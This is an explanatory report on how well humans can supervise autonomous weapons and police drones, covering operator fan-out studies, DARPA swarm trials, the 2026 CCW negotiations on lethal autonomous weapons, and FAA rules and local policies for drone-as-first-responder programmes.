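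Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a similar formula with students who guided simulated robots through a maze. They gave each student 18 robots and counted how many were moving at a time. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, the average was 1.5. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, it was 5.1, and in a maze with fewer obstacles it rose to 9.1.

Faster robots reduced the fan-out, because they reached the next obstacle sooner. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, the average number in motion fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so the students could not keep even one robot moving all the time. The students also intervened earlier than the robots required, because they anticipated problems or did not trust the robots to handle them. The simulated robots never crashed, so people would probably trust real ones even less.

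Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that the predicted number of vehicles one operator can control fell by up to 67% when they included the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator. That would reduce a fan-out of four to little more than one. The main cause was operators' loss of situation awareness. Even when operators only had to deal with exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

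People also reached a limit when machines needed only high-level instructions. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, whether events came quickly or slowly. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline above 16 aircraft. These limits are well above four, but they apply to particular simulated tasks and don't show that someone could check 12 separate attacks.

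Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working, which is different from how many they can stop from doing harm. Suppose one of the four drones begins a wrong attack without raising an alarm, and the supervisor has 10 seconds to catch it. The supervisor looks at each drone for 20 seconds in every 80, so they can see the attack in time only if it begins during those 20 seconds or the 10 seconds before. Even if they recognise the mistake as soon as they look, their chance of catching it is (20 + 10) ÷ 80, or about 38%, far below the assumed 90%.

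### When several drones need help at once

An average also hides the moments when several machines need attention together. If each drone needs attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more need it at a given moment is:

four drones: 1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 1.4%

twenty drones: 1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 26%

By the fan-out formula, one supervisor could handle all twenty drones. A drone that needs attention for 5 seconds in every 100 can work alone for the other 95, and 95 ÷ 5 + 1 = 20. But the supervisor would have no spare time, and about a quarter of the time at least one drone would have to wait. The true share would be higher, because a waiting drone still needs attention and may overlap with the next one.

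Real emergencies also tend to cluster, because jamming, bad weather or a surprise attack can affect every drone in an area. If four drones each needed help 5% of the time, independently of one another, all four would need it at once for only about 22 seconds in 1,000 hours of flight. If jamming affected the whole group for just 1% of the time, they would all need help at once for at least 10 hours. A test in which drones fail one by one would therefore provide little evidence about the situation in which supervision is most likely to fail.

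The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island shows how people may react to such a cluster. Cummings and colleagues describe hundreds of alarms going off within a very short time. The operators concentrated on a few wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that contradicted them.

### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran field tests of one person supervising many machines in its OFFSET programme. In the final exercise, in November 2021, a team led by the defence company Raytheon BBN sent small drones and wheeled robots into a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

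The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. They ordered whole tasks, called tactics, such as surveying a building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and returned when their batteries ran low. On one day, a plan prepared beforehand used eight tactics to send out 91 robots. In terms of fan-out, the commander dealt with eight tasks rather than 91 machines.

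Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range, which amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours. But overload was much more common when the commander was busiest, accounting for 16% of the estimates during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors.

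Several features of the trial make the result less general than the "Yes!" suggests. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single drone. They did not directly measure the work of watching the swarm, which was a large part of the job. The number 100 also needs qualifying, because in the shift with the demonstration the commander deployed 103 different robots over two hours, including simulated ones, and they were not all active at once.

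Colleagues also helped the commander by swapping batteries, watching for danger in the field and passing on instructions about which tactics to use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET system, divides the human work into five roles. In that system, the swarm commander kept track of the situation but did not directly command the robots, while an operator turned the plan into tactics and an engineer monitored the network and the robots' health.

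The difficulties are more informative about intervention than the average workload is. One commander felt "red lined" when picking each drone by hand. The software could not be trusted to choose, because it might have launched real drones instead of simulated ones while members of the safety crew were nearby. Approving individual attacks would also require attention to one machine at a time.

Communications failures also made it hard to intervene. During one shift, the position data arrived at least half a minute late, and the commander said, "We were flying blind." On another day, drones of one model began falling out of the sky in strong wind almost as soon as they launched. The commander's display was not receiving their data, and the order to bring them back came only about six minutes after launch. On both occasions, a 30-second veto window would have been useless even to a calm commander.

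The OFFSET trial shows that one person can direct a large swarm, but it did not test whether that person could catch a wrong attack, so it leaves open whether they could supervise the swarm's use of force. The robots identified enemies and civilians by reading printed codes, which are much easier to recognise than people or vehicles, and they "neutralised" enemies over Bluetooth. In earlier exercises, live video had been of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the connections unreliable.

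A smaller DARPA competition, in which robots searched tunnels and caves, gives some evidence that a supervisor can catch machine errors. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one team that designed its robots to work with very little human help. At the first event, the human supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. A person could still correct these reports, but could not undo a drone's attack on the wrong object. The supervisor's workload also rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the controls.

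*GURU* (2026), a later paper on robot teams, draws a more cautious lesson from OFFSET. It stresses that the commander's workload "repeatedly crossed an overload threshold" and concludes that software should take over much of the coordination without removing the human. It also describes DARPA's CODE programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. Better coordination can keep such a team flying without communications, but the commander still cannot veto its actions during that time.

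### Which windows people can meet

The table combines these results into rough estimates for a trained supervisor with a working link. The boundaries are approximate, because nobody has measured them for weapons under combat conditions.

| Intervention window | One machine | Several machines at once |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 seconds | Too short for most people | Preset limits only |
| 3 to 10 seconds | Can press stop after a clear alarm, but hardly check a target | At most one machine, or one stop button for all |
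| 10 to 60 seconds | Can check a target if the evidence is already on the screen | One to three machines, at 20 seconds each |
| Several minutes | Can ask someone else or look at another source | A small group, if they do not all need help together |

More time helps only if the supervisor has something to check, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little. If the picture arrives 30 seconds late, the supervisor has at most 30 seconds left of a one-minute window.

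When one person supervises many drones, the effects of overload depend heavily on what each drone does while it waits for review. Suppose ten drones find possible targets at the same moment and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to review each target. If the drones need approval to attack, the last one gets its answer after 200 seconds, and some targets may have escaped by then. If each drone attacks unless the supervisor vetoes it within 30 seconds, the supervisor can finish only one review in time, and the other nine drones attack without one, which may kill bystanders.

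A commander can reduce this problem by limiting how many drones may start an attack at once. With a limit of one, the supervisor would have time to review each target. The drones should also break off automatically if the supervisor doesn't respond or the link fails. These rules would slow a swarm down, which is a real military disadvantage, but without them, most of the attacks made possible by adding drones would go unchecked.

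Defences against fast missiles cannot hold fire whenever no operator responds. If the window is only a few seconds, a person can't reliably judge each shot, so avoiding mistaken shots has to depend mostly on limits on the direction, speed, altitude and type of target. The crew can still usefully decide when to switch the automatic mode on and off. They may have minutes or hours to decide, and can use that time to find out whether friendly aircraft are due to pass.

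## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have been discussing in Geneva whether international law should limit where autonomous weapons can operate, for how long and against what types of target, and what a person must be able to do when a machine attacks. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Existing protocols restrict landmines and incendiary weapons, and one bans lasers designed to blind people.

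The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which is open to all members and has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed a set of guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons.

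That principle establishes who is responsible for an attack, but not what that person must know or be able to do. The commander who launches a Harpy is responsible for the launch, and an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is responsible for the approval. States could therefore accept the principle while disagreeing about how much information and control a supervisor needs.

### Meaningful human control

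In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase caught on partly because it let diplomats discuss what people must do without first agreeing which machines are autonomous, and partly because it was vague enough for states with different aims to support.

Heather Roff, who criticized the word "select" in the American definition, worked with Richard Moyes of Article 36 to try to define "meaningful human control" more exactly. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) lists some of their main elements, which include predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and a capacity for timely human intervention. Roff thinks the phrase "in the loop" hinders this work because it doesn't describe how good the control is. Nobody expects an aircraft to go to war on its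 own, so a human is always in some loop.

A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles may behave fairly predictably over open sea, and its crew can switch it off. But if it fires five seconds after detecting an object, the crew has little time to check that object first. Whether the crew has meaningful control depends on what counts as one attack. They probably don't have it if each burst of fire is a separate attack, but they may if the whole defence against a salvo is one attack, because they decided when to turn the gun on and can stop it before the next burst.

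The supervisor of a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters would need to know who is in the street, understand how the software distinguishes a fighter from a shopkeeper, and have enough time to stop each attack. A drone that kept hunting after losing contact would not meet the last requirement.

### Different control for different weapons

Some legal scholars reject a single formula for human control of all weapons. They start from three roles for a person: catching failures that the machine's own safeguards miss, being someone a court can hold responsible, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They then propose if-then rules that set the level of human control according to the weapon's mission, surroundings and abilities.

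By default, a person would have to choose the target, either unaided or from several options that the software suggests. States could agree on exceptions, such as allowing a weapon that only defends against objects to operate under a supervisor with a veto. Human approval of a target chosen by the software might be enough for attacks on people in the desert or on the high seas, where no civilians are present. Loitering, learning and swarming would be reasons for stricter control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

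The ship's gun would therefore need a supervisor who can override it. The drone in the town would need a person who chooses each target, and pressing Confirm on a single suggestion would not be enough. The experiments on automation bias partly support this, since people often follow a single piece of advice even when it is random. It is unclear whether they would judge better with several options, since the software would still decide what the options are.

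The scheme's political weakness is that states would have to agree on each exception. If that required consensus, one government could keep a harmless weapon under the strict default. Navies would need an exception to keep using the automatic mode of ship's guns that nobody objects to today.

### The Red Cross plan

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

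The last restriction excludes objects that, unlike tanks, are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them at the time. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in purely civilian use when the strike arrives.

Under this plan the ship's gun could fire at missiles by itself, but a person would have to select a civilian speedboat that attackers had filled with explosives, because the boat became a military objective through its use. A crew facing several such boats might not have time to do this. The restriction also would not have stopped the battery from shooting down the Tornado, an aircraft on its own side, because the Tornado was military by nature.

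If the drone in the town had software designed to react to the presence of people, it would be illegal however good its supervisor was. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons, and that governments would use them outside war.

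Of the four standards compared here, the ICRC's depends least on a supervisor's attention. Because it would not let autonomous drones target soldiers, an army would not have to show that an operator could notice a surrendering soldier within ten seconds. But it would also place heavy limits on armies. In Ukraine, it would forbid autonomous attacks on soldiers and on the civilian vehicles that both armies rely on.

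### Flexible judgment

The United States prefers to let the required level of human judgment vary with the weapon and the situation, as its own directive does. This resembles the scholars' scheme, with the major difference that each government would decide for itself what level is appropriate.

| Standard | Ship's defensive gun | Anti-personnel drone in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Acceptable if the crew understand it and can stop it in time | Needs an informed person able to stop each attack |
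| Control that varies by weapon and mission | Supervisor with a veto, as an agreed exception | A person chooses each target |
| ICRC plan | May engage missiles and other objects that are military by nature | Banned |
| Flexible judgment | Acceptable with a trained crew | Possible if the government's own reviewers approve |

All four standards can accommodate the gun, at least against missiles. They divide over the drone, and so do the states.

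### What the experts agreed in September

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text. The group met formally for 30 days in that period and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The agreed elements include a characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions based on the law of war, a requirement for human judgment and control, precautions during development and use, and accountability measures. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

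The characterisation covers more weapons than its wording may suggest. Before its adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, he also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it selects which members to attack, the weapon falls within the characterisation.

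This is clearer than the American directive's treatment of the scattered tank column. Drones that can no longer tell the chosen tanks from others of the same model would be choosing within a class. Two identical drones would also be classified the same way, whatever their owners intended. Falling within the characterisation only makes a weapon subject to the other elements, and doesn't in itself make it illegal.

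The wording on human control changed as the text moved towards consensus. In March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. In September Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" in the text then under negotiation. If the adopted text has the same order, it is unclear whether "human" also applies to "control", and a state could argue that software may exercise some of that control. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report also specifies how people are to exercise control and judgment.

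The GGE on LAWS has for some time included in its documents the limits described as most useful in earlier sections. Its 2023 report covered limits on a weapon's targets and operation, as well as training for operators. Its December 2025 draft listed limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. None of these limits includes a figure, so the protection would still depend on the commander who sets them, as it does under the American directive.

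Another late change affects the supervisor more directly. The day before adoption, In den Bosch said he had amended a provision because understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording required only that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The concession is realistic, but it moves the duty away from the person at the console. Patriot's automatic mode could also be understood, but that did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown.

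### What consensus removed

In den Bosch also deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he left the matter for future negotiations. Varella (2026) recounts in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that Belgium had warned in March against reaching consensus by deleting paragraphs.

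The July draft contained no ban on weapons that target people, and it omitted the restriction to objectives that are military by nature, which previous versions had included. These were the two provisions the ICRC most wanted, and it asked for both in August. In den Bosch mentioned neither when he summarised the adopted report.

Switzerland had described the text on 3 September as the minimum it needed to move forward, and further cuts followed. Austria said afterwards that the result was "quite below our expectations" and blamed a few delegations for fundamental last-minute changes. It still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiating a treaty.

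Turkey joined the consensus on nearly opposite terms. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Both countries accepted the same report, so the agreed wording settled little about what a supervisor must be able to do.

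### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the report, opened on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

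Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument instead, as the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has finished drafting.

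This postpones the main dispute, but it is more than another round of discussion because the new mandate calls for an instrument rather than just elements of one. Thöni called the outcome a significant step forward and expects the process to work out which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". A diplomat from a country that wants new law gave what seems a fair assessment, telling Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

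Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons, and Israel also opposed binding rules.

Several other governments kept their options open. In September, Britain had asked for a new mandate within the CCW that could win broad support and draw on legal, military and technical expertise, but it did not call for a treaty. France had been ready to accept the experts' draft as it stood, while reminding colleagues that the draft was not a treaty. China said it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone. That commits it to little, particularly if it keeps its own definition of an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop. India has been more openly sceptical, and voted against the UN General Assembly's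 first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

Many states favour a treaty, but their number is easy to overstate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was published during the conference. JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were members of the convention, just over half of its 128 members. The two counts measure different things, so the increase doesn't show how many governments changed their minds in the three months between them. The conference needed consensus, so neither level of support was enough to decide the matter.

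### Does existing law suffice?

Russia argues against a treaty on the grounds that the law of war applies to every weapon, including those that use AI. Attacking civilians is illegal whether a pilot or a program picks the target. Russia sees no convincing reason for additional bans and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. It accepts that people must control them, but says states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control".

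The argument against a new treaty has some force. Bombing a market is already illegal, so a treaty would add nothing to that rule, and a badly drafted one could do damage. If an autonomous drone chose the wrong target in 5 of every 100 attacks and a hurried pilot did so in 8, banning the drone would cause three more wrong attacks per hundred. But nobody has published such a comparison for targeting people in a town, and the drone would also have to recognise surrender.

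But existing law is not the same for every state. Turkey pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. It insisted that every "must" in the experts' text applies to a state only as far as that state is already bound, and it declined to accept the wording as settled customary law. If governments disagree about what the law requires, telling them to follow it will not produce the same control everywhere. Austria made a similar point when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches".

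The law also regulates results more than supervision. It requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but sets no minimum time for a human to veto an attack and no maximum time for a weapon to operate out of contact. A state that chooses its own forms of control can leave them as vague as the "positive human control" once required of American air defences.

Supporters of a treaty also point to a gap in accountability. When In den Bosch set out this view in March, he noted that existing obligations fall on states and individuals, not machines. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. If a drone's software mistakes a bus for an army truck, the commander can say the error was unforeseeable, the programmer can say someone else chose where to use the drone, and a court may find that nobody had the required intent or knowledge.

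One reply is that the commander is responsible for using the drone where it could not tell the two apart. This works when the risk was obvious, but less well when the software fails in a way its engineers did not expect. Ordinary accidents leave similar gaps, since the loss of the Tornado was not a crime either. Even when nobody has committed a crime, the state that used the weapon can owe compensation. A treaty could narrow the gap by making the breach of a limit an offence in itself. If the limit were one minute without contact and the drone's log showed twelve minutes, a prosecutor would not have to prove what the commander believed about the bus.

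The remaining argument, from human dignity, does not depend on error rates. It holds that it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, even if the decision is correct, because nobody has considered that person's life. This explains why many people object to the drone in the town but not to the gun. The argument is harder to apply once a human has approved the target. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has hardly considered that person's life either, so anyone who accepts the argument has reason to object to some attacks that a human has approved.

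### Can anyone check compliance?

Suppose inspectors examine drones from two armies. The hardware is identical, but one army's software waits for approval before each attack and the other's does not. Checking this difference is much harder than counting missiles, because the inspectors would need to read the code, and an engineer could load a different version after they left.

States have also shown little willingness to open their software to inspection. Turkey asked that nothing in the experts' report be read as requiring it to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Other arms producers would probably insist on the same, so a treaty that depended on inspecting code before use would be nearly impossible to enforce.

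Breaches of some of the proposed rules would leave other evidence. Wreckage can contain the software, and Ukrainian investigators have recovered object-recognition code from Russian drones. A program trained to detect human figures, on a drone with no link to an operator, would be strong evidence that someone had built the weapon to find and attack people. It is much harder to prove afterwards that a supervisor's control was not "meaningful". The difficulty of verification is therefore a reason to prefer numerical limits and the ICRC's bans to a treaty that relies on the word "meaningful". A duty to keep tamper-resistant logs would help in either case, provided that states had to let others inspect them.

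The objection would also apply to most of the law of war, which depends on training, reputation and investigation after the event. These are weak protection against a government determined to cheat, but they influence what officers buy and what lawyers approve. The CCW has no inspectors, and its ban on blinding lasers has worked tolerably well without them. The laser ban is a favorable example, though, because armies gave up little by renouncing those weapons, and drones that finish their own attacks have become far more useful.

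### Will the definitions age?

A treaty written in 2014 might have described a single robot that carried its own sensor and gun, and missed networks that divide sensing and firing among several machines. Opponents of early regulation can reasonably argue that a legal definition will miss later designs or cover harmless systems that its drafters never considered.

The experts tried to allow for this. Their characterisation refers to capability and names no technology, and according to Turkey it is explicitly without prejudice to future understandings. But a definition that covers anything capable of selecting and attacking a target includes weapons that navies have used for decades, so the treaty's restrictions would have to distinguish naval guns from drones.

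Those restrictions need not become outdated quickly. A rule that a weapon may not search for more than ten minutes without a person's renewed approval makes sense whether the weapon recognises targets with a radar, a camera or a language model. The time limit might need revision, which the convention's members could consider at the review meetings they hold about every five years. Waiting also has a drawback, because armies are buying these weapons now and will find them harder to give up once their soldiers depend on them.

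### A treaty without the main producers

If the consensus rule blocks a binding protocol again in 2028, the states that want one could negotiate it in another forum. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials already recommend preparing for this. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. One precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after failing to agree on a ban within it.

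A separate treaty could include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the CCW will probably never adopt while Russia and the United States can veto it. It could also forbid members from buying such weapons or letting allies use them on their territory. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure and would not bind the armies now using the most advanced ones.

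A CCW protocol that included the countries producing autonomous weapons might help the people who supervise those weapons more than even a stricter treaty without those countries, but only if it set measurable limits. The experts' September text has the right headings for such limits. The group has until the end of 2028 to add the numbers, and any member can block them.

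## Police drones sent to emergency calls

The camera drones that American police send to emergency calls are unarmed, so neither the Pentagon's directive nor the Geneva talks cover them. The irreversible step is usually recording someone's garden or deciding that no officer needs to come. Police pilots generally have much more time to intervene than air-defence crews, but local rules mostly determine whether anyone checks the reason for watching a person.

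In a drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programme, a police department keeps drones on rooftops or in docks around a city and flies them to calls, often before officers arrive. Police in Chula Vista, California, began the first programme on 22 October 2018. The drones initially covered roughly a mile around the police building, according to the Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program*. By November 2021 they covered the whole city. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) announced that the programme passed 25,000 missions on 8 May 2026.

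Nobody knows exactly how many departments have followed. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a police guide funded by the US Justice Department, estimated in January 2026 that 1,700 agencies used drones but only several dozen had a DFR programme. The second figure was probably already out of date. Karp (2026), in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, reports that a single supplier, Flock Safety, had DFR contracts with 85 departments.

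### One flight, step by step

The police drone programs in Chula Vista and in Brookhaven, Georgia, both have a human in the loop for the launch. In Chula Vista, an officer called a teleoperator listens to emergency calls live and can send a drone before anyone has dispatched a patrol car. The teleoperator decides independently when to launch, according to GovTech. In Brookhaven, the decision involves two people. A communications operator listens to the call, considers whether a drone could see the location and would help the officers, and then asks a pilot on a rooftop to launch.

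Software can also decide to launch a drone. A gunshot sensor can trigger a launch, so a firework might be enough to send a camera over a street. CJTTEC describes a program called Aerodome, now part of Flock Safety, that can determine whether an emergency call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one. Police in Miami Beach are testing a feature that still depends on a person's request. When an officer asks for backup during a traffic stop, it sends a drone to the location of the officer's body camera.

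The table shows how each step works with a person or software in charge. Departments can mix the two within one flight.

| Step | A person decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Teleoperator hears a call and judges it | Sensor alert or program that sorts calls |
| Launch | Pilot starts the drone, on site or remotely | Drone leaves its dock by itself |
| Route | Pilot steers | Software plans a path to the address |
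| Camera | Pilot points it and starts recording | Plate reader logs the cars in view |
| Following | Pilot keeps a person or car in view | Tracking software does so |
| Return | Pilot recalls the drone | Drone returns if the battery runs low or the link fails |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes a shift from human-operated surveillance to autonomous, AI-based drones. The shift is uneven so far. CJTTEC reports that police in Redmond, Washington, operate their drones mainly autonomously, while Miami Beach still flies most of its missions by hand.

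Automating the drone's route probably matters less to the people below than automating its other tasks. A retired officer explains in the FAA's *Eyes in the Sky* that the drone in Campbell, California, leaves its rooftop box and follows a pre-programmed route to the call. The pilot is on the loop and can usually correct a poor route before it causes harm.

Karp reports that DFR drones record along their whole flight path as well as at the scene, so they can film people who have nothing to do with the call. CJTTEC says each department should decide beforehand when recording starts. Flock's drones often carry licence-plate readers too, and even if a pilot has chosen the destination, nobody decides whether to log each car on the way.

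A drone following a suspect can end up far from the address it was sent to. The pilot can follow the suspect by hand, and software that keeps a chosen person or car in the camera's view has been on sale for years. Continuing to follow someone requires no new decision, so perhaps nobody will check whether the original reason for the launch still holds.

Police drones usually have a simple fail-safe for lost contact. Drones made by the American company Skydio fly back and land by themselves when the connection fails or the battery runs low, and they can release a parachute if they lose control. Unlike the jammed drones over Kyiv, a police drone that loses its connection therefore stops watching the scene.

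### The rules for flying

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no separate rules for these programmes. Its *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) calls DFR "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations". Many departments start under Part 107, the ordinary rules for small drones, which require a certified pilot and, without a waiver, a drone that stays within sight. Certification requires a written exam but no flying test, so departments have to provide the practical training themselves. Miami Beach requires at least 80 hours.

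Most departments that fly drones across a city use a waiver under Part 91, the FAA's general rules for aircraft. Those rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft from the cockpit, which a person at a desk cannot do, so the FAA waives that requirement and imposes other conditions.

Departments used to rely on visual observers, who often watched the sky from rooftops. The FAA still encourages this but no longer requires it under the waiver. Instead, the drone generally stays below 200 feet or close to a building, where crewed aircraft seldom fly. It also carries a flashing light and picks up the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. About 87% of applicants choose this version. The rest have radar or other sensors that can detect aircraft without such signals, which lets them fly at up to 400 feet. The simpler version's equipment would not detect a low helicopter that broadcasts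 no signal, so safety would depend on the drone's height and on somebody noticing the danger.

One person, the remote pilot in command, is responsible for the flight. Skydio's *Obtain a Public Safety Part 91 BVLOS Certificate of Waiver* (2025) explains that the pilot remains responsible even when working far from the dock and checking the drone electronically before take-off. The department itself certifies that the drone is fit to fly.

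These waivers have become much easier to get. According to EFF, the FAA granted 976 DFR waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it introduced a faster procedure, and more than 976 further waivers by February 2026. CJTTEC writes that most applications now take a week, while the old procedure often took months. The FAA's public list, which appears to cover only the faster procedure, had 1,600 entries by the end of November 2026, including fire departments, a wildlife agency and a state prison department. An agency with a waiver wants to fly drones beyond sight but may not have launched a programme.

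A general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, could replace much of this case-by-case permission. The FAA proposed it on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House had been reviewing the text since July and was still doing so on 3 December. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will avoid each other.

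### One pilot and four drones

The FAA based its faster waiver on one pilot flying one drone and considers other ratios case by case. In September 2025, it allowed a single pilot at the Las Vegas police to oversee up to four Skydio drones. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) reports that twelve more public safety agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, received similar approval in March 2026. Player and Stoltz work for Skydio, which sells the drones and helps police apply for waivers. DroneXL, a trade publication, notes that the announcement did not include the conditions of each waiver.

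Skydio argues that its software keeps the pilot's workload manageable. The software plans routes and handles low batteries and lost links on each drone separately. The pilot can take manual control of any drone with one click, or order all of them to pause, descend or return. A group command makes sense because a pilot who had to stop four drones one by one might run out of time if a helicopter appeared.

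The FAA judges these approvals on flight safety. Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that applicants must show that adding drones does not raise the risk of a collision or an injury on the ground, and that the pilot can keep track of the situation as the workload grows. The agency typically limits each pilot to about four drones.

By the fan-out formula, that limit is plausible for keeping drones in the air. But a pilot watching a man with a gun may need to look at one picture almost continuously, which leaves little attention for three other cameras.

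How much this matters depends on what the other drones are doing. In one of Skydio's examples, a fresh drone relieves another that is low on battery. In a second, the pilot sends a drone to a new call while the first flies home. In both cases, the pilot has essentially one scene to watch. By contrast, Keith Kauffman of Flock Safety envisions one person running "multiple drones in multiple locations". With four drones over four separate calls, three cameras at any moment would lack the pilot's full attention. A department could avoid this by allowing each pilot four drones in the air but only one or two live scenes.

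### Who may decide to watch someone

The FAA's rules are about collisions and injuries. A drone can comply with its waiver, flying at 180 feet with its lights on and a certified pilot in charge, and still film a family in their garden for ten minutes. Whether police may do this depends on the department's policy, state law and the courts.

Three California police departments differ in who decides whether to launch a drone. The Chula Vista Police Department's *Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Operations* (2020) requires authorisation from the chief or an "authorized designee", depending on the mission. In practice the teleoperator decides, so the chief has presumably delegated that power. The San Luis Obispo Police Department's *Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Operations* (2024) requires authorisation from a supervisor or watch commander. The San Diego Police Department's proposed *Surveillance Use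 Policy* (2026) requires an incident commander to request a drone for a specific purpose and a specially trained supervisor to approve each use.

San Diego's procedure is the strictest of the three, but it allows flights for a broad range of purposes, including watching large gatherings for signs of a coming crime and any other mission the chief considers necessary for public safety. Chula Vista bans "random surveillance activities" but does not define "random". It says it does not use its DFR drones for patrol or general surveillance. Both departments require precautions to protect bystanders' privacy. In Chula Vista, operators may not intentionally film places where people reasonably expect privacy unless they have a warrant or there is an emergency.

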